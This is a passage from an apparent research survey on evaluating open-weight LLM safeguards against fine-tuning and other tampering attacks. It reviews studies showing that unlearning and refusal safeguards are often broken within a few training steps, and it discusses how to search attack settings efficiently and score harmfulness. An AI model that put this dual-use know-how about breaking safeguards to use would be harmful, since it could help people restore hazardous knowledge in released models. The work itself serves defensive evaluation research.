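The need for such tests has grown since gpt-oss came out. Amazon (2026) published a comparison of models alongside its open-weight model Ergo. On one coding benchmark in that comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 77.9%, while OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra scored 71.2%.

Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data before it released the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, while its predecessor had scored 33%. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account unusually frank, but points out that it appeared in a launch post and not a technical report.

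These scores describe the model as released. A fine-tuning test would show how much training an attacker needs to recover the missing 9.5 points, and Moonshot is well placed to run one because it already knows what the model scores with the material included. It is unclear whether Moonshot has done so, or whether Amazon and Mistral, which released Large 4 in October, ran fine-tuning attacks on their models. Amazon's announcement mostly covers benchmarks, speed and cost, so a model card is more likely to report such a test.

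Even a thorough fine-tuning test covers only part of the threat. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) found that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning remain brittle under changes that need no training.

### Objections to relying on experts

Expert work is hard to reproduce. Two specialists may try different ideas on the same model, and a failed attack may only mean that the evaluator hired the wrong specialist. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier papers that broke defences made this worse by presenting only the final, successful attack, so readers never learned how the researchers found it or what else they tried. They therefore documented their whole process, including their first guesses, and released their code. Twelve of the thirteen teams whose defences they broke replied and confirmed the results.

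Evaluators of open-weight language models can only partly use that remedy, because a detailed account of a successful attack also helps attackers. OpenAI published its method in outline and kept the fine-tuned models private. Evaluators can still log every attempt, give the full log to outside reviewers under confidentiality, and publish a version without the dangerous details. The public version can include the number of ideas tried, the runs and hours spent on each, the total compute and the scores. Attackers couldn't repeat the work from these figures, but readers could use them to answer the question that the gpt-oss paper leaves open.

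Unfair comparisons between models are harder to correct. If one safeguard lasts three days and another lasts three weeks, the difference may come from the specialists rather than the safeguards. It helps to give each model the same number of hours and the same compute, and to report the best score after each day to show how quickly each safeguard failed. But a team that attacks two models in turn applies what it learned from the first to the second. An evaluator can have two teams attack the models in opposite orders, at twice the cost. A fixed list of attacks or a standard adaptive search is still better for ranking many models.

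The most serious objection is that failed expert attacks give no statistical bound on the attack success rate, because the expert chose them instead of sampling them at random. Failed random runs do give a bound, but it applies only to attacks within the declared distribution, and the expert is supposed to look outside it.

Experts can also give reasons for thinking that an attack is close to the strongest possible. For one of the thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues cut a detector's accuracy from 30% to 11%. They argued that a much stronger attack was unlikely, partly because the defence was simple and partly because doubling the number of steps and adding ten restarts gained only one more percentage point. They acknowledged that this was a judgement, not a proof, and left finding a stronger attack as an exercise for readers.

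A log of the ideas tried and their scores makes the decision to stop easier to check. If the best score rose with each of the last four ideas, the evaluator stopped too early. If the last ten ideas added nothing, the attack may be close to its limit, or the team may have run out of good ideas. An outside reader can also suggest an idea missing from the log for a second team to try first.

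## Whether strong attacks are common, clustered or a matter of luck

The best way to search for attacks on a safeguard depends on how common strong attacks are and whether they cluster in the configuration space. If a third of all configurations break the safeguard, five random runs will find one 87% of the time, so the choice of method hardly matters. If only 1% do, an adaptive search helps when configurations near the successful ones partly succeed. If the successes are isolated, systematic coverage or an expert's guess is a better choice. Luck also affects the result, since a configuration may succeed with one random seed and fail with the next.

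### Signs of broad and narrow regions

Strong attacks seem to be common against most published safeguards. TamperBench broke every model within 40 trials per attack, but its search was mostly adaptive, so it may have found strong attacks quickly even if they were not common. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* attacked TAR, RepNoise and its own safeguard, BECON, at six learning rates. At three neighbouring rates, spanning a factor of ten, all three safeguards ended with harmful scores between 48% and 56%. An evaluator who drew rates evenly on a logarithmic scale across the tested range would pick one within that tenfold range 43% of the time. However, these scores do not measure general ability, so a utility constraint might exclude some of the attacks.

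*AsFT* (2025) describes a similar pattern for two defences that rely on special training data. They worked only within a narrow range of learning rates, and harmful scores rose rapidly outside it. Both defences are meant for companies that control the fine-tuning, so someone who has downloaded the model could leave them out.

Other evidence suggests that strong attacks occupy narrower regions of the search space. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) studied abliteration, an attack that suppresses refusals without training. On models with 8 billion parameters, the full search tried 96 configurations, and 20 random ones reached on average 66% of the full search's success rate. If three of the 96 had been about as strong as the best, 20 random draws would have included at least one of them about half the time, so probably only a few configurations reached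 full strength. Trying 20 random configurations may be enough for an attacker, but it gives a tester a poor estimate of the worst case.

Repeating one kind of attack many times can also miss a weakness to another kind. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) tested its safeguard, SEAM, with 20 seeds at each of five learning rates and reported stable results. But *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* found that models with SEAM still gave harmful answers under attacks that need no training.

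### Eleven attacks on 74 models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested whether different attacks exploit the same weaknesses. They ran 11 kinds of attack on 74 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Of these, 65 had been trained to try to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Che and colleagues produced 64 of them by applying eight unlearning methods and saving eight versions during training with each. The 65th was a TAR model released by its developers. The other nine were existing models: the original, seven variants with further refusal training, and one trained to comply with everything.

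Five attacks changed only the prompt. GCG and AutoPrompt use the model's gradients to choose words, while BEAST uses the model's word probabilities to search for adversarial text. PAIR has another language model write and revise the text, and the fifth attack is a prompt written by a person.

The other six tampered with the model. Two altered its internal representations, at the input layer or a later one, and one pruned the 15% of weights that mattered least. The remaining three were fine-tuning attacks. Two of these trained an adapter, one on harmless text and the other on data chosen for the attack, and the third trained all the weights on data chosen for the attack.

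The table shows the best version from each unlearning method. The first three figures are accuracy on the biosecurity exam, where the original model scored 70%. The unlearning score is 0 for the original model and 1 for a model that does no better than guessing on this exam but keeps all its general ability.

| Method | What the training does | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
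|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Makes predictions worse on hazardous text only | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
| RMU | Disturbs representations of hazardous text | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RMU + LAT | Adds simulated attacks on representations | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | Turns these representations into noise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| ELM | Imitates a model without the knowledge | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
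| RR | Redirects these representations | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| TAR | Trains against simulated fine-tuning | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |
| PB&J | Removes directions that hazardous text depends on | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |

Tampering restored most of the lost accuracy for every method except TAR, whose models often did not write fluently. A single training step on 64 examples was enough to raise accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Che and colleagues write that all their fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps, but their list of settings includes several with 25 or 50 steps.

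### A few shared weaknesses

Che and colleagues then tabulated how much each of the 11 attacks raised each model's accuracy. They applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few weighted combinations of the attack results that reproduce most of the differences between models. Three components explained 89% of the variation among the unlearning models and 96% among the nine safety-tuned ones. One component would have explained all of it if each model had a single level of weakness that determined all 11 results. The researchers conclude that robustness lies in a "low-dimensional" space and that different attacks exploit related mechanisms.

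The percentages may overstate how similar the attacks are. The analysis gives more weight to attacks whose results vary more, and fine-tuning raised accuracy far more than prompts did. If the results of two attacks had a standard deviation of 15 points, the other nine attacks had one of 4 points, and all 11 were unrelated, three components would still explain 78% of the variation. Also, nine models allow at most eight components, which makes it less surprising that three explain 96%.

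Che and colleagues also weighted each unlearning model by its unlearning score. TAR was the only method that held up against fine-tuning, but under this weighting its best version counted about a tenth as much as the best RR version, so the analysis mostly describes safeguards that fine-tuning breaks easily.

### Which attacks an evaluator can drop

Correlations between pairs of attacks are more useful for deciding which attacks to leave out. Across the 65 models, correlations between prompt attacks ranged from 0.78 to 0.97. If two attacks correlate at ρ, knowing one's result leaves a fraction √(1 − ρ²) of the other's standard deviation unexplained. That fraction is 24% at 0.97 but 63% at 0.78, so only the most highly correlated attacks are close to redundant.

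The tampering attacks correlated more weakly with one another than the prompt attacks did, and even the harmful fine-tuning attacks differed considerably among themselves. An evaluator of an open-weight model can therefore run fewer prompt attacks but should test fine-tuning with both adapters and full-weight training. The evaluator should also test fine-tuning on harmless text, because its results resembled those of pruning and some prompt attacks more than those of harmful fine-tuning.

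Che and colleagues also used the results of three attacks to predict how well the strongest prompt attack would work on models from a held-out unlearning method. The five best trios all included at least one tampering attack, and most mixed different types. These five came from about 220 possible trios and had nearly equal prediction errors, so variety probably matters more than the exact choice of attacks.

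The stronger of the adapter and full-weight attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as a secret prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of them. These results support using a fine-tuned model as an upper estimate for prompt attacks. But an evaluator of open weights needs to predict the strongest fine-tuning attack, and the tests did not cover that.

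All 74 models also come from the same pretraining run, which may make their weaknesses more alike. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied 150 models with a billion parameters each. They did three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets, then gave the model from each run the same safety training twice, using different random seeds. They measured how often each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts succeeded against each model.

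| What differs between two models | Correlation of their weaknesses | Best of 91 jailbreak templates stays the best |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-training seed | 0.984 | 67% of pairs |
| Pretraining seed as well | 0.811 | 27% of pairs |

If fine-tuning attacks behave like these prompts, an attack that looks redundant on one base model may be the strongest on another. Evidence for dropping an attack should therefore come from the base model being tested, for example from tests of an earlier safeguard on that model.

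### Which settings matter most

Leaving out a setting can save more runs than leaving out an attack, because each setting multiplies the number of configurations. Analysts commonly rank settings with functional analysis of variance. They fit a random forest, a prediction model made of many decision trees, to the scores and split the variance of its predictions among the settings and their combinations (*To tune or not to tune?*, 2021). A setting's importance is its share of that variance.

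In ordinary training, the learning rate is usually the most important setting. In *LSTM* (2015), a study of an older type of neural network, it always accounted for more than two thirds of the variance in performance, while momentum, an optimizer setting, accounted for less than 1%. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) also ranked the learning rate first for language models, followed by the shape of its schedule. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, had almost no effect. If fine-tuning attacks are similar, an evaluator can fix the minor settings and test many learning rates. Adaptive search should then work well because few settings are left to search.

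But the settings that matter most across the whole space can differ from those that matter most near the best configuration. *Auto-PyTorch Tabular* (2020) found that the number of layers mattered most overall, while the learning rate mattered most near the best configuration. The evaluator needs the ranking near the best configuration, because the effective number of settings that matter there determines how hard the strongest attack is to find.

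*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harmfulness rose with the learning rate and then levelled off, but peaked and then fell as the number of examples or the batch size grew. Testing only two extreme values of either of those last two settings would be a poor choice because it could miss the peak.

### How much the data matter

The training data may matter as much as any numerical setting. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on two general question-and-answer datasets, neither about safety. Harmfulness rose substantially in every case. When they kept the questions and training procedure but replaced the human answers with the model's own, harmfulness rose much less. This suggests that the damage came mainly from the content or format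 of the answers, not from fine-tuning itself.

*Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) links the loss of safety to general dataset features, including prompt length, sentiment and variety of vocabulary. An evaluator could use these features to choose datasets that differ from one another. A surrogate model can often predict the score at a learning rate between two tested ones, but it has little basis for predicting the effect of a new dataset from a few others. It is therefore sensible to choose a few varied datasets by coverage or expert judgement, then search the numerical settings adaptively within each.

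### Training noise and measurement noise

Scores vary even when the attack configuration is fixed, for two reasons. The first is training noise, which means that different seeds produce different attacked models. An attacker can exploit this by rerunning the attack, so it counts towards the worst case. The second is measurement noise, which arises because the evaluator scores each model on a limited number of prompts and answers. A high score due to luck in the test doesn't make a model more useful to the attacker.

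Fraser and colleagues scored the same model five times and found enough variation to affect a researcher's conclusions. They also repeated each fine-tuning run with five seeds, and in the most extreme case the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

A rough calculation separates the two sources in that case. The test had 440 prompts with yes-or-no results, so a score near 0.78 has a standard error of about √(0.78 × 0.22/440), or 0.02. The range of five normally distributed values averages about 2.3 standard deviations, so a range of 0.09 suggests a total standard deviation of 0.039. Because variances add, training noise accounts for √(0.039² − 0.02²), or about 0.03. Training noise was probably lower in the typical case, since this case was the most extreme.

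An attacker can exploit some of the randomness in a model's answers by sending the same request again. One of the fine-tuned models refused a request in one test and complied with it in another. If the assumed attacker can repeat requests, the evaluator should score the most harmful of several answers to each request.

### Why the best score is too high

Choosing the highest of many scores also tends to select one that measurement error has inflated. Suppose 40 attacked models are equally harmful and each measurement has a standard error of 0.03. The highest of 40 independent values from a normal distribution is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring model will seem 2.16 × 0.03, or about 0.065, more harmful than it is. If all 40 have a true score of 0.46, the highest measured score will probably appear to refute a claim that no attack exceeds 0.5.

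The error is smaller when the models' true scores differ. If those scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, the best measured score is only about 0.02 too high on average, because the top model probably is one of the strongest. Using the same prompts for every model also helps, since an unusually easy set raises all the scores together and has little effect on which model comes first, though it still makes the reported score too high.

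Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured this kind of error on ordinary tasks. They trained 36,000 models, repeatedly choosing the best of 30 random configurations using either the data for the final report or separate data. Choosing on the reporting data inflated accuracy on every task, but often by less than other sources of noise, and it hardly changed the ranking of models when all were treated the same way. A comparison of two safeguards can therefore still hold if both have had the same number of runs, but the error can change whether a safeguard appears to meet a fixed threshold.

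The evaluator can correct the error without further training by scoring the leading models again on fresh prompts and reporting only the new scores. If the evaluator rescores five leaders and reports the highest result, a small error remains, because the highest of five values is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With four times as many prompts, the standard error falls to 0.015 and the remaining error to at most about 0.017.

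Chang and colleagues used a similar method to find the prompts that broke each model most often. They chose the top tenth of prompts using half of the model's answers and measured the success rate on the other half. Using new answers to the same prompts removes the effect of lucky samples, but new prompts are needed to check whether the original set happened to suit the attack.

### A new configuration or a new seed

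After each run, the evaluator can try a new configuration or repeat a promising one with a new seed. The better choice depends on two variances. Let σ_C² be the variance of the configurations' average scores and σ_S² the variance between seeds within a configuration, both without measurement noise. Two runs of the same configuration then have a correlation of

ρ = σ_C² / (σ_C² + σ_S²).

Let m be the average score over all configurations and s the total standard deviation, √(σ_C² + σ_S²). If the leading configuration scored y, a Gaussian process predicts a score of m + ρ(y − m) for a rerun with a new seed, with a standard deviation of s√(1 − ρ²). For a new configuration, the predicted score is m and the standard deviation is s. The evaluator can then compare the expected improvement over the record from a rerun with that from a new configuration.

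Suppose m is 0.40, s is 0.20 and the leader scored 0.70. A new configuration has an expected improvement of 0.006.

| ρ | Predicted score of a rerun | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.019 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

Here, a rerun is better unless seeds make almost no difference or configurations make no difference at all. But if the best score so far is only average, a new configuration is better. When ρ is 0.5, its expected improvement is 0.080, compared with 0.069 for a rerun. A new configuration can also become the better choice after disappointing reruns. With ρ at 0.5, if four reruns of the 0.70 leader average 0.45, the expected improvement from a fifth falls to 0.005, slightly below that from a new configuration.

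This rule considers only the next run, so it undervalues new configurations, which might turn out to score highest and be worth repeating. Comparing whole plans avoids this problem. The next table shows how far the best of 40 runs would exceed the average score if s were 0.14 and scores followed bell curves.

| Plan | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 configurations, one seed each | 0.30 | 0.30 |
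| 8 configurations, five seeds each | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 30 configurations, then 10 more seeds for the leader | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Giving every configuration five seeds is the worst of these plans because it uses most of the runs on weak attacks. Trying many configurations once and repeating only the strongest is better.

The evaluator needs a rough estimate of ρ, but published figures vary widely. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) studied how much private training data fine-tuned models reveal. The standard deviation between seeds was about half of that between configurations, which makes ρ about 0.8. In the three-seed test of safeguards, the standard deviation was 20 points for RepNoise and less than 1 for BECON.

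An evaluator can estimate a safeguard's seed variance, σ_S², by rerunning ten randomly chosen configurations once each. Half the average squared difference between each configuration's two scores estimates σ_S² plus the measurement variance, so the evaluator subtracts the measurement variance to get σ_S². With ten pairs, the standard error is about 45% before the subtraction, which is still enough to distinguish a safeguard like RepNoise from one like BECON.

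The calculation assumes that the seed matters equally at all settings, which is doubtful. RepNoise's scores varied widely in the three-seed test, apparently because the learning rate was between one where the safeguard held (13%) and one where it broke (55%). If the seed matters most near the boundary between settings where attacks fail and settings where they succeed, a small change in settings may help an attack more than several new seeds. An evaluator who gets widely different scores from one configuration should therefore also try similar ones.

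### The missing measurement

Publishing several hundred random runs against a strong safeguard would largely settle whether strong attacks are common, clustered or a matter of luck. The models from *Deep Ignorance*, whose developers filtered hazardous text out of the training data, would be a good target because they appear to resist more fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried. TamperBench's runs can't substitute for this set because most of them are adaptive rather than random.

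Suppose the evaluator draws 400 configurations from a declared distribution and repeats 50 of them with a second seed. If 2% of configurations succeed, the first 400 runs would contain about eight successes. If 0.5% succeed, the runs would contain about two, with a 13% chance of none. The evaluator could then fit a surrogate model to half the runs and check whether it predicts the successes in the other half. Good predictions would favour adaptive search, and poor ones would favour coverage or experts, unless the repeated runs show that the successes were mostly luck.

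At one hour per run, all 450 runs would take one machine about 19 days, though attacks on a strong safeguard may need to run longer. The evaluator could publish the scores but share the exact settings only with other evaluators, who could then test different search methods on the recorded runs without training more models.

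## Whether short runs and small models can replace full tests

An evaluator could try many more configurations by stopping weak attacks early or testing a smaller model, instead of giving every configuration a full run on the full model. Either way, the shorter or smaller-model runs have to rank configurations in nearly the same order as full runs would.

### Successive halving

In successive halving, the evaluator trains many configurations for a few steps, scores them, drops the worst half, and repeats with more steps until one is left. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, used this method to tune ordinary machine-learning models. It typically reached about the same accuracy as standard methods in a tenth of the time.

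The evaluator can also drop more than half of the configurations each round. For example, the evaluator could start 64 randomly drawn configurations with 16 steps each and keep the best quarter after each round.

| Round | Configurations | Steps each | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 4 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The whole search takes 4,096 training steps, as many as four full runs. Running all 64 configurations in full would take 65,536.

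These figures assume that each round restarts from the original model. Continuing from saved weights would lower the total to 3,328 steps, but this conflicts with some learning-rate schedules. If the learning rate falls to zero by step 16, further steps at that rate won't change the weights. If the evaluator stretches the schedule over 1,024 steps instead, the first score measures the start of a long attack, which may differ from a complete short one.

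Early scores are useful only if they are close enough to the final ones. Let h(t) be a configuration's score after t steps and H its final score, and suppose that

|h(t) − H| ≤ e(t),

where e(t) shrinks as training goes on. Two configurations whose final scores differ by Δ are certain to be in the right order once e(t) is below Δ/2. If early scores can be off by 0.10, they reliably separate an attack that ends at 0.80 from one that ends at 0.50, but not from one that ends at 0.65. Jamieson and Talwalkar prove that successive halving finds the best configuration if the budget is large enough. How large depends on e(t), which the evaluator doesn't know. Without it, they point out, nobody can rule out that a dropped configuration would have ended up the best.

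### The cost of scoring

The search above scores models 85 times, compared with 64 times when every configuration is run in full. Suppose a full attack takes 50 minutes to train and 10 minutes to score. Running all 64 in full takes 64 hours. Successive halving takes 200 minutes of training and 850 minutes of scoring, or 17.5 hours in total. It cuts training time by a factor of 16 but total time by a factor of only 3.7, because scoring takes about four fifths of the search's time.

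Using a quarter of the test prompts in the first round would reduce the total to 9.5 hours. It would also double the standard error of the first-round scores, for example from 0.024 to 0.048 if the full test has 440 yes-or-no prompts and the score is near 0.5. The scores may be close together after 16 steps, so many of the first-round eliminations could be due to this noise.

### Hyperband

With a fixed budget, the evaluator must choose between many short runs and a few long ones. Many short runs are better if good configurations can be identified early. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) removes the need to guess whether they can by repeating successive halving with different starting lengths. With the same limits as above, it runs four groups.

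| Starting configurations | Steps before first cut | Configurations that reach 1,024 steps | Training steps | Scorings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 1 | 4,096 | 85 |
| 22 | 64 | 1 | 3,712 | 28 |
| 8 | 256 | 2 | 4,096 | 10 |
| 4 | no cut | 4 | 4,096 | 4 |

This comes to 98 configurations, 16,000 training steps and 127 scorings. At the speeds assumed above, it takes about 34 hours, compared with 98 hours for running every configuration in full.

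The last group is ordinary random search and gets about a quarter of the training steps, so Hyperband is only about four times as slow as random search even if early scores are worthless. *DEHB* (2021) describes the general guarantee as "at most a constant times slower". Li and colleagues found Hyperband 5 to 30 times faster than popular Bayesian optimization methods on a variety of problems. But it doesn't use the results of earlier configurations when it draws new ones, so Bayesian optimization can overtake it in longer searches. An evaluator can combine the two by using a surrogate model to propose the configurations that enter each group.

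Stopping early also weakens the statistical bound. If all 64 configurations in the first group fail at 16 steps, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that at most 4.6% of draws would succeed at that length. Only the four configurations in the last group run to 1,024 steps without being selected by their early scores. If all four fail, the bound for 1,024-step attacks is 53%.

### Safeguards that delay an attack

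Suppose 5% of configurations break a safeguard by step 1,024, but all configurations score about the same for the first 200 steps. The first two cuts in the 64-configuration search are then random, and the four configurations that reach 256 steps have a 19% chance (1 − 0.95^4) of including one that breaks the safeguard. Running four randomly chosen configurations in full would give the same chance for the same number of training steps, while running all 64 in full would give a 96% chance.

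Early cuts give worse results if the successful configurations start slowly. A high learning rate may raise harmfulness within 16 steps but ruin the model by step 200, while a lower rate may take longer to break the safeguard but keep the model useful. The first cut would favour the high rate and could drop every configuration that would have succeeded. Applying the utility constraint at each cut helps only if the model has already lost utility by then.

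Some safeguards are meant to cause delay. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats resistance to fine-tuning as a matter of slowing training down. If the slope of the training loss can change by at most L per unit of distance, the standard learning rate is 1/L, so a developer who raises L forces the attacker to take smaller steps. The paper's defence, SpecDef, greatly enlarges part of a weight matrix and adds a layer that cancels the change. The model's answers stay almost the same, but the model breaks down under ordinary fine-tuning. With SpecDef at a high enough setting, this happened within about ten steps at all five learning rates tested.

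Neither short nor long runs would find a successful attack on such a model. But Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who understands the method can restore fast training by adding layers, using resources that grow in proportion to the model's size. An evaluator who tests only standard fine-tuning, at any length, would miss this attack.

The same researchers tested nine earlier safeguards, all added to a Llama model after its original training. They attacked each at five learning rates with three seeds, for up to 510 steps, and counted the steps until the model scored above 60% on a biosecurity exam. At three of the learning rates, all nine safeguards failed after an average of 20 to 90 steps. At another learning rate, seven of the nine lasted all 510 steps.

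For these safeguards, stopping runs early would usually have dropped the right configurations, but 16 steps would have been too soon. TAR took at least 66 steps on average to fail at each of the five learning rates, so a first cut at 64 steps would have been safer.

A short attack can also make a weak safeguard look strong. Booster protected Qwen3-8B against the weakened attack by Hossain and colleagues but not against their full attack. The weakened attack ran for at most 64 steps, though it also used much less harmful data.

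### Ten thousand steps against filtered models

Early scores are probably least informative when a developer has filtered hazardous text out of the original training data. The attacker then has to teach the model new material, which should take longer than uncovering knowledge it already has.

In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), with and without filtering the data. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strong version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. A weaker version used a small classifier to restore nearly half of the documents flagged in the final stage. Filtering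 took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard biosecurity exam, where random guessing scores 25%. To measure the effect of filtering, the researchers therefore first removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 44% and the weakly filtered one 34%. On a second test, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance.

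The attacks fine-tuned the models on scientific text about biological threats for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Each model went through four runs, two that changed all the weights and two that trained an adapter. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with leading safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't change the filtered models' biosecurity scores, but it quickly undid one of the other safeguards.

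The researchers compared their attacks with those in ten earlier studies that tried to recover hazardous biological knowledge. The longest earlier attack ran for 3,000 steps, with one example per step. Qi and colleagues used up to 1,000 steps and batches of up to 64, or at most 64,000 examples, counting repeats. The new attacks ran for 10,000 steps and processed 160,000 examples, more than any of the earlier attacks on either measure. That was ten times as many steps as Qi and colleagues used, but only 2.5 times as many examples.

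Even so, the researchers write that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount". Anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, because the hazardous-knowledge datasets and exams they used cost more than $200,000 to create. It is unknown how much a cheaper dataset would weaken the attack.

The paper lists other limits too. The models were weaker than others of their size and had not been trained to follow instructions, and the exam measures only a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Stronger attacks may exist. None of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning combined with passages that contained the answers.

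The attacks were also narrow, because all four runs on each model used the same learning rate and data. Rosati and colleagues attacked the strongly filtered model for at most 510 steps. It reached only 48% at one learning rate, but at another it passed 60% after an average of about 126 steps. The 10,000-step attacks used a learning rate between these two, so learning rate probably doesn't explain the whole difference in results. The training data may also have differed, and the scoring almost certainly did, because Rosati and colleagues give Llama-3.1-8B a starting accuracy of 48%, whereas *Deep Ignorance* gives the instruction-trained version 72%.

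The retest therefore doesn't refute the original result, but it is a reason not to treat 10,000 steps as the model's general level of resistance. One 10,000-step attack takes about as many steps as 20 attacks of 510 steps each. Filtered models learn slowly, so an evaluator needs some long runs, but should first use shorter ones to choose the data and learning rate.

### Scoring the whole attack

A score taken only at the end can't distinguish a safeguard that fails at step 50 from one that fails at step 400. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore score models at regular intervals during an attack. After t steps, a model's tamper resistance score is

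TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t),

where Safety is the share of wrong answers on the biosecurity exam and Capability is the average accuracy on three general exams. The tamper resistance integral adds up these scores over an attack of T steps:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt.

The published values are all below 1, so they appear to be averages over the attack. Suppose two models keep a Capability of 0.6 throughout a 500-step attack, and each model's Safety drops from 0.75 to 0.35 when its safeguard fails. The model that fails at step 400 averages 0.40, and the one that fails at step 50 averages 0.23.

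Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models with four sets of attack data, scoring them every 100 steps up to step 500. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defence against tampering, scored highest at 0.358. TAR scored lowest, at 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its Safety averaged 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the biosecurity questions correctly. Guessing would get 25%, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. The score multiplies Safety by Capability, which averaged 0.144 for TAR, and this keeps such a model from ranking as safe.

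The models that did best on average also did well against each of the four datasets, which suggests that one or two datasets may be enough for a rough ranking. Small differences in score mean little, however. A Llama model with one defence scored 0.005 higher than an undefended model from a slightly newer generation (0.321 versus 0.316), but halving the batch size changed the undefended model's score by 0.022.

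An average over time is useful for comparing delays, but it can hide the worst case. A safeguard that fails just before the last step still gets a high average, even though an attacker would keep the final weights. The evaluator should also report the highest harmfulness score at any checkpoint where the model meets the utility constraint.

Models did not deteriorate steadily, and some temporarily recovered during the attack, so successive halving could drop an attack during a brief dip if it relies on one checkpoint. Some of the dips may be noise, because each exam had only 100 questions and an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 points.

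An evaluator can check whether early scores are reliable for a particular safeguard by running 12 random configurations in full and scoring each at 64, 256 and 1,024 steps. A correlation above about 0.5 between the 64-step ranking and the final ranking is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The evaluator should also check where the strongest final attacks ranked at 64 steps, because the first cut could drop them even if the overall correlation is good. If none of the 12 attacks succeeds, this check can't show whether a successful one would have survived the cut.

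### Testing a smaller model

The compute needed to train on the same data is roughly proportional to a model's size, so one attack on a model with 70 billion parameters takes about as much compute as nine on a model with 8 billion. But the smaller model can replace the larger one in tests only if it has the same safeguard. A developer can build a small version for testing, but an outside evaluator usually has to use whatever the developer released.

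Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured how model size affects the difficulty of finding good settings. They trained language models of different sizes from scratch, using random configurations of settings, and compared their loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Having a 95% chance of drawing at least one such configuration requires 37 random runs with the smaller model and 10 with the larger one.

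The effective number of settings, estimated by fitting the noisy quadratic distribution, also fell toward one as models grew. Training the models on more data affected it much less.

Small models take little compute to train but are hard to tune. When the researchers tried to predict the loss of larger models from that of smaller ones, they found no pattern with 4 configurations per size, a visible but imprecise one with 64, and accurate predictions only with 256. An evaluator who tries ten attacks on a small model could likewise mistake poor tuning for a strong safeguard.

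If fine-tuning attacks followed the same trend, strong configurations would be more common on the full model than on a small version. A failed search on the small model would then be weak evidence that the full model is safe. But these results concern pretraining, and they may not carry over to attacks on safeguards for several reasons.

Pretraining starts from random weights, and nobody has tried to make it difficult. A developer who trains a safeguard against common attacks is trying to make successful configurations rare, and this could outweigh any effect of size. Pretraining is also measured by loss, which changes gradually, whereas an attack has to get past a safeguard without reducing the model's general ability too much. Lourie and colleagues kept the source of the training data fixed and warn that their method may not work when the source changes, yet the choice of data is one of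 an attacker's main decisions. Their largest model had 268 million parameters, far fewer than most models that people would want to attack.

Direct evidence shows no clear trend in vulnerability to attack with model size. Hossain and colleagues found that models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to attack as smaller ones from the same families. In the tests by Dahlgren and Muhamed, the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored higher than those with 0.6 and 4 billion. Evaluators can use a small model to debug the attack software and find settings to try, but the final scores should come from the model the developer plans to release.

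### Reusing configurations from other models

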